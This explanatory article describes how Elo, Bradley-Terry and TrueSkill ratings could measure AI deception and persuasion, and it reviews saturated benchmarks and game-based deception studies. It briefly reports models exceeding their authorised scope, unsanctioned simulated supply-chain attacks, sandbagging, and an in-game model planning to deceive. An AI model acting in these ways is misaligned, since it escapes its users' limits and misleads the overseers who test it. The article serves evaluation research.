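# Pairwise ratings as a measure of dangerous AI capabilities

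## Why rate a dangerous capability instead of scoring it?

A pairwise rating is a number that summarises a competitor's wins and losses against others. The difference between two competitors' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Chess players have used such ratings for decades, and more recently AI researchers have applied them to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some researchers have proposed using them for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause serious harm if used, mainly deception and persuasion.

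The usual alternative to a rating is a benchmark with a fixed set of tasks and a maximum score. Fixed tests are simple to run and easy to explain, but during 2026 the best models reached or approached the top score on several of them. When every strong model gets nearly full marks, a test cannot show which model is stronger, or whether next year's is stronger still. Pairwise contests have no maximum score, but it is an open question whether ratings therefore track growth in deception and persuasion more reliably than fixed tests do, or only replace this problem with another.

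### What the evaluations are for

Developers and governments test for dangerous capabilities because they use the results to make decisions. OpenAI sets capability thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. When early tests of a model called Astra could not rule out that level, OpenAI stepped up its testing of the safeguards and security controls around the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body established in 2023, has the broader aim of giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks. It studied more than 30 of the most advanced systems in two years.

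Evaluators measure what a model can do differently from what it tends to do. To measure capability, they try to remove whatever might hold the model back. For AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the testers disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and they warn that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on. To measure a tendency, evaluators leave the model a choice and count what it does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and could stray outside its permitted scope. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet on September 28, 2026, AISI reported that in its own simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than previous OpenAI models. The two findings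 need not conflict, because a tendency measured in one setting may not hold in another.

Capability figures are uncertain in a different way, because they reflect what evaluators managed to get a model to do. AISI has found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power during a test changes the measured capability. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

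Ratings of deception and persuasion mostly measure capability. A game that assigns a model the role of deceiver can show how well the model deceives in that role, but it gives little evidence about whether the model would deceive anyone unasked.

### Deception and persuasion

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) distinguish lying from deception in *Among Us*, a study of language models playing the game of that name. They define lying as intentionally stating something factually incorrect, and deception as a statement or action, true or false, that aims to mislead others and gain an advantage. A car seller who answers a question about the brakes by praising the new tyres has said nothing false, but may still have deceived the buyer.

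Language models also make false statements without any aim, which researchers call hallucinations. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso classify these as lying without deception. That fits poorly with the word "intentionally" in their own definition, so it seems cleaner to call a hallucination just a false statement. This matters for measurement because a test that counts false statements will count honest mistakes and miss the car seller. According to the same two researchers, earlier studies of deception in AI agents typically looked for a false statement or gave the model a choice between two options. Neither method gives a model much room to devise its own ways of misleading someone over a long exchange.

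Persuasion means changing what someone believes or intends by communicating with them, whether the arguments are true or false. It overlaps with deception, but either can occur without the other. A model can persuade a smoker to quit using only accurate statistics, and it can deceive by quietly concealing its part in a failed project without arguing for anything. Persuasion is dangerous only when it is strong enough and someone uses it to do harm, as a fraudster could with the same skill. AISI has studied persuasion at scale, and *Science* published its experiments on the persuasive capabilities of conversational AI in December 2025.

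### How a fixed test runs out

A measure is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. On a 200-question test, a model that scores 98% misses four questions and a model that scores 99% misses two. The second model fails half as often, whereas a gain from 50% to 51% would cut failures by only a fiftieth. But the two scores look alike, and anyone who remembers an earlier jump from 60% to 80% will probably conclude that progress has stopped.

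Scores also vary by chance. If each answer is an independent draw, a model whose true success rate is 98% will usually score between 96% and 100% on a 200-question test. Near 98%, a one-point difference can be distinguished from chance only on a test with more than a thousand questions. Errors in the answer key also distort scores. If two of the 200 listed answers are wrong, even a model that answers every question correctly will score only 99%.

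A prominent case from 2026 is ARC-AGI-3, which tests general reasoning rather than a dangerous capability. Its small turn-based games come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), humans could solve all of the games, while the best AI systems, as of March, scored below 1%. By September, OpenAI had announced that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" it with 99.9%, along with a very hard mathematics test (98%) and a cybersecurity test (100%). The first perfect score followed in November. The foundation's leaderboard, *Results*, shows GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, GPT-6 at 99.95% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%.

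The test had saturated only on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, which produced the perfect score. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference for the earlier model. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, which raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%.

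The second qualification is that ARC-AGI-3 scores how few moves a player needs compared with people, not the share of games solved, so a score of 99% does not mean that the player failed one time in a hundred. The human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the test players who finished it, drawn from about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, in the adapted setup, beat that median on 96% of levels and needed about half as many moves on average. Because the score stops at 100%, it can show little of that advantage.

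A saturated test can hide large differences between models. On ARC-AGI-1, its oldest test, ARC Prize lists ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dated June to November 2026, that all scored 98.5%. They include Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6.2. On ARC-AGI-3, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 35%, while GPT-6.2 scored 100%, or 70.3% on the standard setup.

The other case does concern a dangerous capability. Evaluators use a cyber range, a simulated computer network, to test whether a model can carry out an attack. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6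 Astra in 11 of 11. The institute had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive had expected it to last much longer.

This result is clear and alarming as evidence of danger, but the range measured capability poorly because every model scored either zero or 100%. A fixed test can be uninformative at both the bottom and the top of its scale. AISI first saw its earlier, easier range solved in April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. That 30% success rate leaves room to see the next model do better or worse. Twelve successes in twelve runs leave no room for a higher score, and they are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 78% upwards.

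Evaluators have ways to keep fixed tests useful despite saturation. One is to record something besides success, such as cost. Constantin reports that the median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, two models that the success rate does not distinguish. Another is to include tasks that no current model can do. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, describes a cyber test with four grades of difficulty in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "Elite" ones, so the test still had plenty of room to measure improvement.

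Models can quickly run out of room to improve on a fixed test. By the ARC Prize Foundation's account, ARC-AGI-1 remained useful from 2019 to 2024, whereas ARC-AGI-3 went from launch to a near-perfect score in about half a year. Test questions can also leak into training data, and Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* that developers find this hard to prevent. The foundation suspects something similar happened with its first two tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used their colour code while solving a puzzle, although the code was not in the prompt. Such leaks can raise a model's score without a matching rise in its ability.

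### Rating by contest

Measuring skill without a top score was a problem in chess long before it was one in AI. Nobody can say what a perfect game looks like, so a chess exam would have no natural maximum. The physicist Arpad Elo devised a rating system that needs only the results of games. A player gains points by winning and loses them by losing, and beating a strong opponent earns more than beating a weak one. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 in the stronger player's favour. The ratings can separate two players who would both get full marks on any set of chess puzzles, because one of them may still win two out of three games against the other.

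Pairwise rating came to language models through public voting. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known example, people submit whatever prompts they like, and the site gives each model an Elo score based on how its answers compare with those of other models. Liu and colleagues credit such systems with a freshness, variety and scale that fixed tests lack, but they caution that an Elo score reflects average performance on whatever prompts people happen to send. In their simulation, where each new model was built only to maximize its Elo score, the models became steadily more specialized in the skills that the prompts over-represented.

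Ratings are attractive for measuring dangerous capabilities because they have no fixed maximum. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso describe their deception rating as an "unbounded" measure. They argue that static tests go out of date as models improve or as developers optimise for them, whereas a multiplayer game sets no limit in advance on how sophisticated the play can become. Whether the scale is unbounded in practice depends on having opponents strong enough to test the best player.

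Deception and persuasion are natural candidates for rating because their difficulty depends on the other party, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem is fixed. Deceiving an observer gets harder as the observer gets sharper, and persuading a listener gets harder when the listener is well informed or hears a good argument from the other side. An examiner also couldn't write an answer key for "mislead this person", since the same words may work on one listener and fail on the next. Games and debates readily provide the opponents and outcomes that a rating needs. In a social deduction game such as Mafia or Among Us, a hidden minority deceives a majority that tries to expose it, and the rules determine who won. In a debate, two models argue opposite sides and a human or machine judge decides between them.

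Pairwise contests don't establish how high a rating must be to cause concern. OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold describes a feat, so a tester can check whether a model has performed it. A deception rating of 1,700 means only that a model has beaten certain opponents at a certain rate. If those opponents were other language models, the rating alone doesn't show whether a person would have been fooled.

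## How do Elo, Bradley-Terry and TrueSkill turn wins into numbers?

All three methods assume that every competitor has a hidden strength, and that wins and losses are noisy evidence of it. They differ in how they estimate that strength from the results. Elo adjusts the ratings after every game. Bradley-Terry finds the ratings that best fit all the games at once. TrueSkill stores two numbers for each competitor, an estimate of strength and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is.

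### From strengths to rating points

Suppose that the odds between two competitors equal the ratio of their strengths. A model of strength 3 then beats a model of strength 1 three times out of four. With si and sj for the strengths of competitors i and j:

P(i beats j) = si / (si + sj)

Raw strengths are awkward to work with, because a champion's may be thousands of times a beginner's. Ratings therefore use a logarithm, which turns ratios into differences. If R = 400 × log10(s), a tenfold advantage in strength is worth 400 rating points, and the formula becomes:

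P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400))

Two competitors with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points raises the stronger one's chance to 64%, 200 points to 76%, and 400 points to 91%, the 10-to-1 odds mentioned earlier.

The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would change no prediction. The zero point of the scale is therefore a convention. In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, Elo (1978) kept 2000 as the reference point for a strong club player because chess players were already used to it, and remarked that other numbers would have worked as well. The compilers of many rating lists set the scale by giving one competitor, called the anchor, a fixed rating.

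The formula also makes the strong assumption that odds multiply along a chain. If A leads B by 200 points and B leads C by 200, the odds are about 3.16 to 1 in each pairing, so A should beat C with odds of 10 to 1. This allows comparisons between models that have never played each other. It also means that no set of ratings can reproduce results in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

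Elo originally used a slightly different curve, based on the assumption that a player's performances are normally distributed around an average, with a standard deviation of 200 points. His table gives 92% for a 400-point lead, where the formula above gives 91%. According to *TrueSkill*, by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, most versions of Elo now use the formula above, which supporters say fits chess results better. The curves differ more at 800 points, where the weaker player wins about one game in 100 under the formula but only about one in 430 under Elo's original curve. The win rate implied by a very large lead therefore depends on an assumption that few games can test.

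### Elo: one game at a time

Elo's method needs only the two current ratings and the result of the latest game:

R' = R + K(S − E)

Here R is the old rating and R' is the new one. S is the result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss), and E is the expected result from the probability formula. K sets how much a single game counts.

If a model rated 1600 plays a model rated 1500, its expected result is 0.64. With K = 32, a win adds 32 × (1 − 0.64), or 11.5 points, to its rating, and a loss subtracts 32 × 0.64, or 20.5 points. A draw subtracts 4.5 points, because the favourite has done worse than expected. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. If the favourite wins 64% of such games and loses the rest, its gains and losses cancel out on average. If it wins more often, its rating rises until its expected result matches its actual average.

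A high K makes the rating reflect real improvement sooner, but it also lets luck move the rating more. According to Elo, the World Chess Federation used a K of 10 because its players were experienced and their strength fairly stable, while the United States federation used 32 for a more varied membership. Even when a competitor's strength is constant and its opponents' ratings are accurate, its rating will fluctuate, with a standard deviation of about 53 points at K = 32 and about 29 points at K = 10. Playing more games does not remove this fluctuation. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) states the general result that a running Elo score does not converge to the true value, whereas a score fitted to all the games does, provided that a true value exists.

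The order of the games also affects Elo ratings. Suppose models A and B both start at 1500 and play each other ten times, winning five games each. If A wins the first five and B the last five, B finishes about 50 points ahead (at K = 32), and reversing the order puts A ahead by the same margin. Later games count for more because each update partly overwrites the earlier ones.

Elo ratings depend more on recent games than on older ones, which is sensible for chess players because recent games better reflect their current form. A language model with fixed weights doesn't change between games, so the order of its games should not affect its rating. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that rankings from a single sequence of games were unstable, especially between models with win rates close to 50%. Analysts can reduce this problem by shuffling the games many times and averaging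 the resulting ratings, although each individual rating still depends on the order of the games.

### Bradley-Terry: all the games at once

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model, the formula with the ratio of strengths, in 1952 to analyse taste tests in which people say which of two samples they prefer. Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* (1982) credits Ernst Zermelo with finding the formula first, apparently proposing it for chess in 1929.

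The usual way to fit the model is maximum likelihood. For any set of ratings, the formula gives a probability for each game's actual result. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole record, and the best ratings are those that make this product as large as possible. The order of the games doesn't affect the ratings, because a product is the same in any order.

Consider three models that play ten games in each pairing. A beats B 7–3, B beats C 7–3, and A beats C 8–2.

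| Pairing | Actual wins | Lead implied by this pairing alone | Fitted lead | Wins expected from the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 7 of 10 | 147 | 131 | 6.8 |
| B against C | 7 of 10 | 147 | 131 | 6.8 |
| A against C | 8 of 10 | 241 | 263 | 8.2 |

The results of the three pairings are slightly inconsistent. A's 147-point lead over B and B's 147-point lead over C would put A 294 points above C, but the direct games between A and C suggest a lead of only 241. The fit spreads this discrepancy over all three pairings. With B fixed at 1500, A is rated 1631 and C 1369.

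At the best fit, every model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A should win 6.8 games against B and 8.2 against C, for a total of 15, which is how many it won. To find the strengths, a computer starts with equal values and updates them in repeated passes. On each pass, it divides each model's wins by a sum over its games, in which each game counts as 1 divided by the two models' combined strength. In the example, the first pass gives strengths of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and further passes settle at 0.59, 0.28 and 0.13. Bradley reports that about ten passes usually give four correct decimals.

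Once the schedule is set, the ratings depend only on each model's total number of wins. A model's rating depends heavily on which opponents it faced, but not on which of them it beat. If two models each play the champion and a novice, one that beats only the champion gets the same rating as one that beats only the novice. This follows from the assumption that a single number describes each competitor, and it can hide useful information.

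Pooling results can also hide disagreement between judges. In an example from the 1952 paper, which Bradley retells, two judges compared pork from pigs raised on three diets. One judge preferred the first diet in one of ten comparisons, and the other preferred it in seven of ten. The pooled scores for the three diets were 8, 12 and 10, which suggests no great difference between them and hides the main finding, that the judges had different preferences.

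### The model that never loses

Maximum likelihood can't give a finite rating to a model that wins all its games. Suppose a model has played one opponent ten times and won every game. Ten straight wins would have a probability of 39% if its lead were 400 points, 91% if it were 800, and 99% if it were 1,200. Every increase in the lead makes the record more probable, so no finite lead is the best fit. A model that loses all its games has the same problem in the other direction.

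Elo notes that his formula for rating a single tournament gives an indeterminate result for a 100% score. The running update always produces a number because each win adds a finite amount. But for an unbeaten model, that number reflects K and how many games the model has played, so it is no more informative than the indeterminate result.

The usual remedy is a prior, a statement of what the analyst considers plausible before seeing the games. One convenient kind, which Bradley describes from work by Roger Davidson and Daniel Solomon, amounts to adding imaginary games to the record. Adding one win and one loss turns a 10–0 record into 11–1 and gives a lead of 417 points. Adding only half a win and half a loss turns it into 10.5–0.5 and gives a lead of 529 points. Both choices are reasonable, and the 112-point difference comes entirely from the prior.

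When a model wins every comparison, evaluators can use a prior to keep its rating finite, but they need to see it lose some comparisons to estimate how strong it is. This matters for dangerous capabilities because the undefeated model is the one they most want to measure.

### TrueSkill: an estimate and its uncertainty

Herbrich and colleagues developed TrueSkill at Microsoft for online video games, where people play in teams, many sides can compete at once, and new players join constantly. Each player has a mean, which is the best estimate of their skill, and a standard deviation, which measures the uncertainty in that estimate. Everyone starts with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 25/3, or about 8.3. TrueSkill and Elo use different scales, so the size of a lead can't be compared between them.

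TrueSkill treats a player's performance in one game as skill plus random variation, and assumes that whoever performs better wins. After the game, it updates the mean and uncertainty of each player's skill estimate using Bayes' rule, which combines earlier beliefs with new evidence. If two newcomers play and draws are impossible, the winner's mean rises from 25 to 29.2 and the loser's falls to 20.8. Both standard deviations shrink from 8.3 to 7.2.

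TrueSkill changes ratings more when the result is more surprising. Suppose two established players have means of 30 and 20 and a standard deviation of 1 each. If the favourite wins, each mean moves by about 0.02. If the favourite loses, each moves by about 0.34. The change also grows with the player's own uncertainty, so newcomers' ratings move faster than veterans' without anyone having to choose a value for K, as in Elo.

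For team games, TrueSkill adds up the performances of each team's members and compares the totals. When a team wins, every member's mean rises, with the largest increases for those whose skill was most uncertain. For games with many sides, TrueSkill treats the whole finishing order as a chain of comparisons in which the first side outperformed the second, the second outperformed the third, and so on.

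Herbrich and colleagues compared TrueSkill with Elo on thousands of games from the test version of the shooter Halo 2. When eight players fought individually, TrueSkill predicted the wrong order for 30.8% of pairs of players, compared with 32.1% for Elo. TrueSkill was also slightly better in one-on-one games and in large teams, but slightly worse in teams of four. Its advantage was clearer when each system was tested on the games the other rated as most evenly matched. In one-on-one games, TrueSkill was wrong on 31% of the games selected by Elo, and Elo was wrong on 41% of those selected by TrueSkill.

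TrueSkill assumes that a team's performance is the sum of its members' performances, which is doubtful for social deduction games. If four newcomers play two newcomers, standard TrueSkill gives the larger team a nearly 99% chance of winning because it has more players. But the designers of Mafia gave the smaller team secret knowledge so that it could beat the larger one. Even in Halo 2, Herbrich and colleagues suspected that skills did not simply add up in games between teams of four, which were mostly capture-the-flag.

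*MINDGAMES* (2026), a report on a competition between language-model agents, uses TrueSkill for games with two to six players, including Secret Mafia. The organisers valued how it handles teams and agents that have played different numbers of games. They also report each agent's total reward, because any rating system is sensitive to the match schedule and to what counts as a win.

A TrueSkill leaderboard may not display the mean estimate of a player's skill. Microsoft's Xbox Live showed the mean minus three standard deviations, so that only players who were very probably good could reach the top. A newcomer therefore starts at 0. If the mean stays at 25 while the standard deviation falls to 2, the displayed score rises to 19, even though the mean estimate of the player's skill hasn't changed.

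### Ties and unequal roles

People who compare two chatbot answers often call it a tie. The simplest way to handle ties is to count each as half a win and half a loss, as chess does. Another is to leave them out. The choice can change the rating gaps considerably. If a model has 40 wins, 20 losses and 40 ties against another, it leads by 70 points when ties count as half-wins and by 120 points when they are left out.

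Dropping ties seems to have little effect on the order of a ranking. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that it left the rankings unchanged on three public datasets. On a fourth, with 45 models, only two pairs swapped places. A more careful approach gives ties a probability of their own. In Davidson's version, which Bradley describes, a tie is most likely between equals and becomes less likely as the difference in strength grows. TrueSkill similarly declares a draw when two performances differ by less than a set margin.

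Unequal roles need a larger change to the model. The taste tests had a mild form of this problem, because the sample a person tries first may have an advantage regardless of its quality. Bradley describes a model that multiplies the first item's strength by a constant. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) gives the same kind of multiplier for any contest in which one side has an advantage. Multiplying strength by a constant is equivalent to adding a fixed number of points to the rating.

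The same device works for games of deception. Each model gets two ratings, D for its results as a deceiver and T for its results as a detector. The role advantage, h, is the number of points that the deceiving role is worth:

P(deceiver i beats detector j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Tj − Di − h)/400))

Suppose that deceivers of average skill beat detectors of average skill in 30% of games. The role term h is then −147 points. A model that wins 30% of its games as a deceiver is average in that role, and a model 200 points better would win 58%. Without the role term, both models would be rated lower if they were dealt the deceiver role more often. *Game Arena* (2026), which rates models at Werewolf, a game similar to Mafia, objects that Elo and similar ratings often mix a model's skill with the base win rate of the roles it was dealt. It therefore reports a separate contribution for each role.

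With a role term h, the deception ratings alone can't show whether every model has become better at deceiving by the same amount. Adding 50 points to every deception rating and subtracting 50 from h changes no prediction, so the game results can't determine the two separately. The analyst has to choose a convention, such as making both kinds of rating average 1500. The estimate of h then reflects both the rules of the game and how well this set of models deceives compared with how well it detects. If every model became 50 points better at deceiving and the analyst applied the same convention to the new games, the deception ratings would stay the same and the whole gain would appear in h.

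### How uncertain is a rating?

A model that wins 70 of 100 games against one opponent has an estimated rating lead of 147 points, with a 95% interval of about 73 to 221. With 700 wins in 1,000 games, the interval narrows to about 124 to 171. Arpad Elo wanted at least 30 games before treating a player's rating as established, which he estimated was enough to make it accurate to within roughly 100 points. Many differences between models on a crowded leaderboard are much smaller than 100 points.

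With many models and uneven schedules, analysts often estimate the uncertainty in the ratings with a bootstrap. From a record of 1,000 games, they draw 1,000 at random, allowing repeats, and fit the ratings again. They do this many times, and the middle 95% of each model's ratings form its interval. For its Werewolf ratings, *Game Arena* resampled 31,472 games 1,000 times.

A bootstrap measures only the chance variation in which games were played and how they turned out. It doesn't account for errors from a biased judge or an unrepresentative set of opponents. It also doesn't help with an unbeaten model, because resampling a record of ten wins always gives ten wins.

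Rankings need more caution than ratings do. Arena, the company that now runs the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, lists each model's best and worst possible rank beside its position. The best rank is one more than the number of models whose entire confidence interval lies above the model's own. The two ranks show when a model in fourth place could be as high as second or as low as seventh.

Errors add up when there are many comparisons. Fifty models form 1,225 pairs, and if each pair's confidence interval is wrong 5% of the time, about 61 will be wrong. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) therefore uses wider intervals that hold for all pairs together. It places one model above another only if their interval rules out a tie, and it derives each model's range of ranks from these pairwise results.

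### Why the leaderboards left Elo

Chatbot Arena started in May 2023 with running Elo ratings, and its organisers soon noticed that these varied a lot. They tried to find a K that kept the ratings stable while still letting new models rise quickly, and eventually averaged the ratings over 1,000 random orders of the games. In December 2023 they switched to Bradley-Terry, and they explain why in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023). A leaderboard has the full record in one place and most of its models stay the same, whereas a chess federation needs a method that many organisers can apply locally, as results come in, to players who change.

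The switch hardly affected the order of the models. Its main benefit was better confidence intervals. The old intervals were too wide because they included variation caused by shuffling, while the new ones were wide only for recently added models with few votes. The new method also required LMSYS to treat each version of a model as a separate competitor. It had been pooling two versions of GPT-4, and once it separated them, the March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152. Voters may have preferred the older version, but LMSYS also considered whether the gap came from changes in the voters and prompts, or from a lack of games between the older version and newer models.

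Arena has used Bradley-Terry since then. The company, then called LMArena, released its leaderboard code, which calculates confidence intervals from a formula instead of a bootstrap and reweights the data to treat models with few battles fairly. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model must receive at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard.

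Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking Unraveled*, tested whether the choice of method makes a difference. They compared Elo and Bradley-Terry with Glicko, an extension of Elo that tracks the uncertainty of each rating, and with a method that ranks models by simulating a random walk from losers towards winners. One dataset, from Chatbot Arena, had 57 models and 244,978 games, with about 950 games for some models and over 30,000 for others. The other, SLAM, was small and balanced, with 11 models and just over 500 games for each.

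Neither Elo nor Bradley-Terry was better at everything on the Arena data. Daynauth and colleagues looked at groups of three models in which the first usually beat the second and the second usually beat the third. Bradley-Terry ranked 77% of these groups in that order, and Elo ranked 68% correctly. But when the researchers fitted the ratings to three quarters of the games and predicted the rest, Elo scored highest, at 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.88 for Glicko and 0.82 for Bradley-Terry.

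They argue that Bradley-Terry did worse because it overestimated the strength of dominant models such as GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. This explanation is probably incomplete. In a standard Bradley-Terry fit, each model's predicted total wins equal its actual total in the games used, so the errors more likely lie in how the method divides those wins among opponents. That would point to the assumption that each model has a single strength, which Elo also makes.

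Elo predicted results well, but Daynauth and colleagues advise against using it for language models. Its accuracy depended more on its settings than the other systems' did, and the best K was below the customary 32. Its rankings also still depended on the order of the games. On the SLAM data, two runs that each averaged 10,000 random orders ranked some models differently. They recommend Bradley-Terry for small or balanced sets of games and Glicko for large, uneven ones.

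Organisers of a deception tournament can usually set the schedule, so that advice favours Bradley-Terry with a role term. It also suggests that a good schedule matters more than the method. On the balanced data, all four methods predicted about equally well, and Bradley-Terry's ranking was almost identical to a ranking by plain win rate (correlation 0.98).

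## What have deception ratings from games shown?

Researchers have rated language models' deception using Among Us, Mafia, Werewolf and some related social deduction games. They assign models to the two roles, run many games and record which side wins. When the hidden minority wins, they credit each model on that side with a win, and they use the same games to rate detection. Models clearly differ in how often they win as deceivers, but the studies disagree about whether deception is improving faster than detection.

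### How Among Us becomes a rating

The main example is the Among Us study by Golechha and Garriga-Alonso. In the game, five crewmates and two impostors share a spaceship, and the impostors know each other's identity. Crewmates go from room to room completing tasks. Impostors pretend to do tasks, kill crewmates when nobody else is around, and move through vents that only they can use. When someone reports a body or presses the emergency button, the players hold three rounds of discussion and vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or getting rid of both impostors. The impostors win by killing enough crewmates or surviving until the 50-step limit.

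Each model received the rules, its role and a record of what it had seen, but no examples of deception and no personality to imitate. On each turn it wrote a summary of events, a plan and an action. One impostor, played by Llama 3.3 70B, killed a crewmate and then planned to call an emergency meeting to draw attention away from the killing.

Every model started with a rating of 1500. After each game, the researchers updated each impostor's rating using Elo's rule with K = 32, as if it had played one opponent with the five crewmates' average rating. Suppose that average is 1500. If the impostors win, one rated 1500 gains 16 points and a partner rated 1700 gains 7.7. If they lose, the first drops 16 points and the second drops 24.3. Both impostors get the same win or loss, even if the crew ejected one at the first meeting and the other won alone. The researchers calculated detection ratings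 from crewmates' results in a similar way.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games with 18 models that were popular in April 2025, choosing the players at random. The games cost about $2,000. On average, each model would have played about 228 times as an impostor and 571 times as a crewmate.

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, had much higher deception ratings than the others. Smaller models and those without such reasoning detected deception about as well as the most advanced ones. Compared with the other models, those trained with reinforcement learning on tasks, which rewards a model for successful results, were better at deceiving than at detecting deception. For models released from early 2024 to spring 2025, the curve fitted to ratings by release date rose for deception but not for detection.

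The researchers describe their conclusion, that progress at the frontier favours deception over detection, as a "surprising impression". This caution is appropriate because most of the models trained with reinforcement learning were also newer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of being newer.

### Do the numbers add up?

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso call their deception rating "unbounded". Impostor win rates in these games ranged from about 35% to 60%, so no model came close to winning every time. Against crewmates of the same average strength, a 60% win rate implies a lead of 70 rating points and a 35% rate implies a deficit of 108, so the best and worst deceivers should be about 180 points apart.

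That spread is too large to be luck. With about 228 games each, the highest and lowest win rates among 18 equally good models would typically differ by around 12 percentage points, about half the observed range. But each model's win rate is uncertain by six or seven percentage points in either direction, or about 45 rating points, so the games can distinguish the best deceivers from the worst but not models with similar ratings.

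The published deception ratings are harder to interpret because two charts based on the same 2,054 games show them on different ranges. The rating axis runs from 1500 to 1900 in the chart that compares deception ratings with win rates, and from 1350 to 1650 in the chart that compares deception with detection. The different widths may not mean much, since an axis can extend beyond the data, particularly to fit error bars.

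The rating levels are a bigger problem. A model rated 1900 that wins 60% of its games should have faced crewmates with an average rating of about 1830, yet the axis for detection ratings runs only from 1400 to 1550. If the crewmates averaged 1500, the win rates would imply deception ratings between about 1390 and 1570. These ratings fit the lower range well but the higher one badly.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso don't explain the discrepancy. A 400-point gap, the full height of the first chart, would mean odds of 10 to 1, but the win rates imply an odds ratio of only about 2.8 to 1. Adding a constant to every rating in one chart wouldn't change the gaps between models, so it can't account for this mismatch. The win rates are the safer guide to how much the models differ.

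The formula also has no term for role advantage. If the rules favour crewmates, they will tend to raise detection ratings and lower deception ratings, so a 1500 in one role doesn't represent the same skill as a 1500 in the other.

The researchers' comparison of the two roles avoids part of this problem. They drew a diagonal line on their chart through the average deception and detection ratings, which cancels out any advantage that is the same for every model. A model above the line is better at deceiving than at detecting, relative to the other models. Because the line passes through the averages, the models can't all lie above it, so the chart can show which models lean towards deception but not whether models as a group deceive better than they detect.

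### The opposite result in Mafia

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. They used the game Mafia to test models' skill at deceiving and at catching a deceiver, and found that detection improved faster than deception.

In this version of Mafia, five villagers face one Mafia player. The Mafia player eliminates someone each night, and each day the survivors talk for three rounds and then vote on whom to eliminate. The villagers win only by voting out the Mafia player. If every vote eliminates somebody, they have at most two chances before a single villager is left and the Mafia player wins.

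Engels and colleagues had each of 14 models play as the villagers against each model as the Mafia player, and recorded how often the villagers won. They then fitted a deception rating and a detection rating for every model to all of these win rates at once. They used Chatbot Arena ratings as a proxy for general ability, and these ranged from 1103 for Llama 3.2 3B to 1377 for a version of GPT-4o. Both game ratings rose roughly linearly with general ability, but detection rose faster than deception.

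Any advantage that the rules of Mafia give villagers doesn't explain the steeper line. If that advantage is the same for every model, it raises all detection ratings equally and doesn't change the slope.

The two studies imply different trends for games in which the same model plays both sides. As models get better, villagers should win more of these games if detection improves faster than deception, and fewer if deception improves faster. Running such games with a series of increasingly capable models, under both sets of rules, would test these predictions without ratings.

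### Why might the studies disagree?

One likely reason is how the researchers filled the teams. In Among Us, each crew was a random mixture of models, so a good detector was usually one of five and a good deceiver one of two. If a team's strength is the average of its members' strengths, a model 100 points better than the others at deceiving raises its team's average by 50 points, but one 100 points better at detecting raises its team's average by only 20. Since the ratings depend on team results, they would then understate differences in both skills, especially detection.

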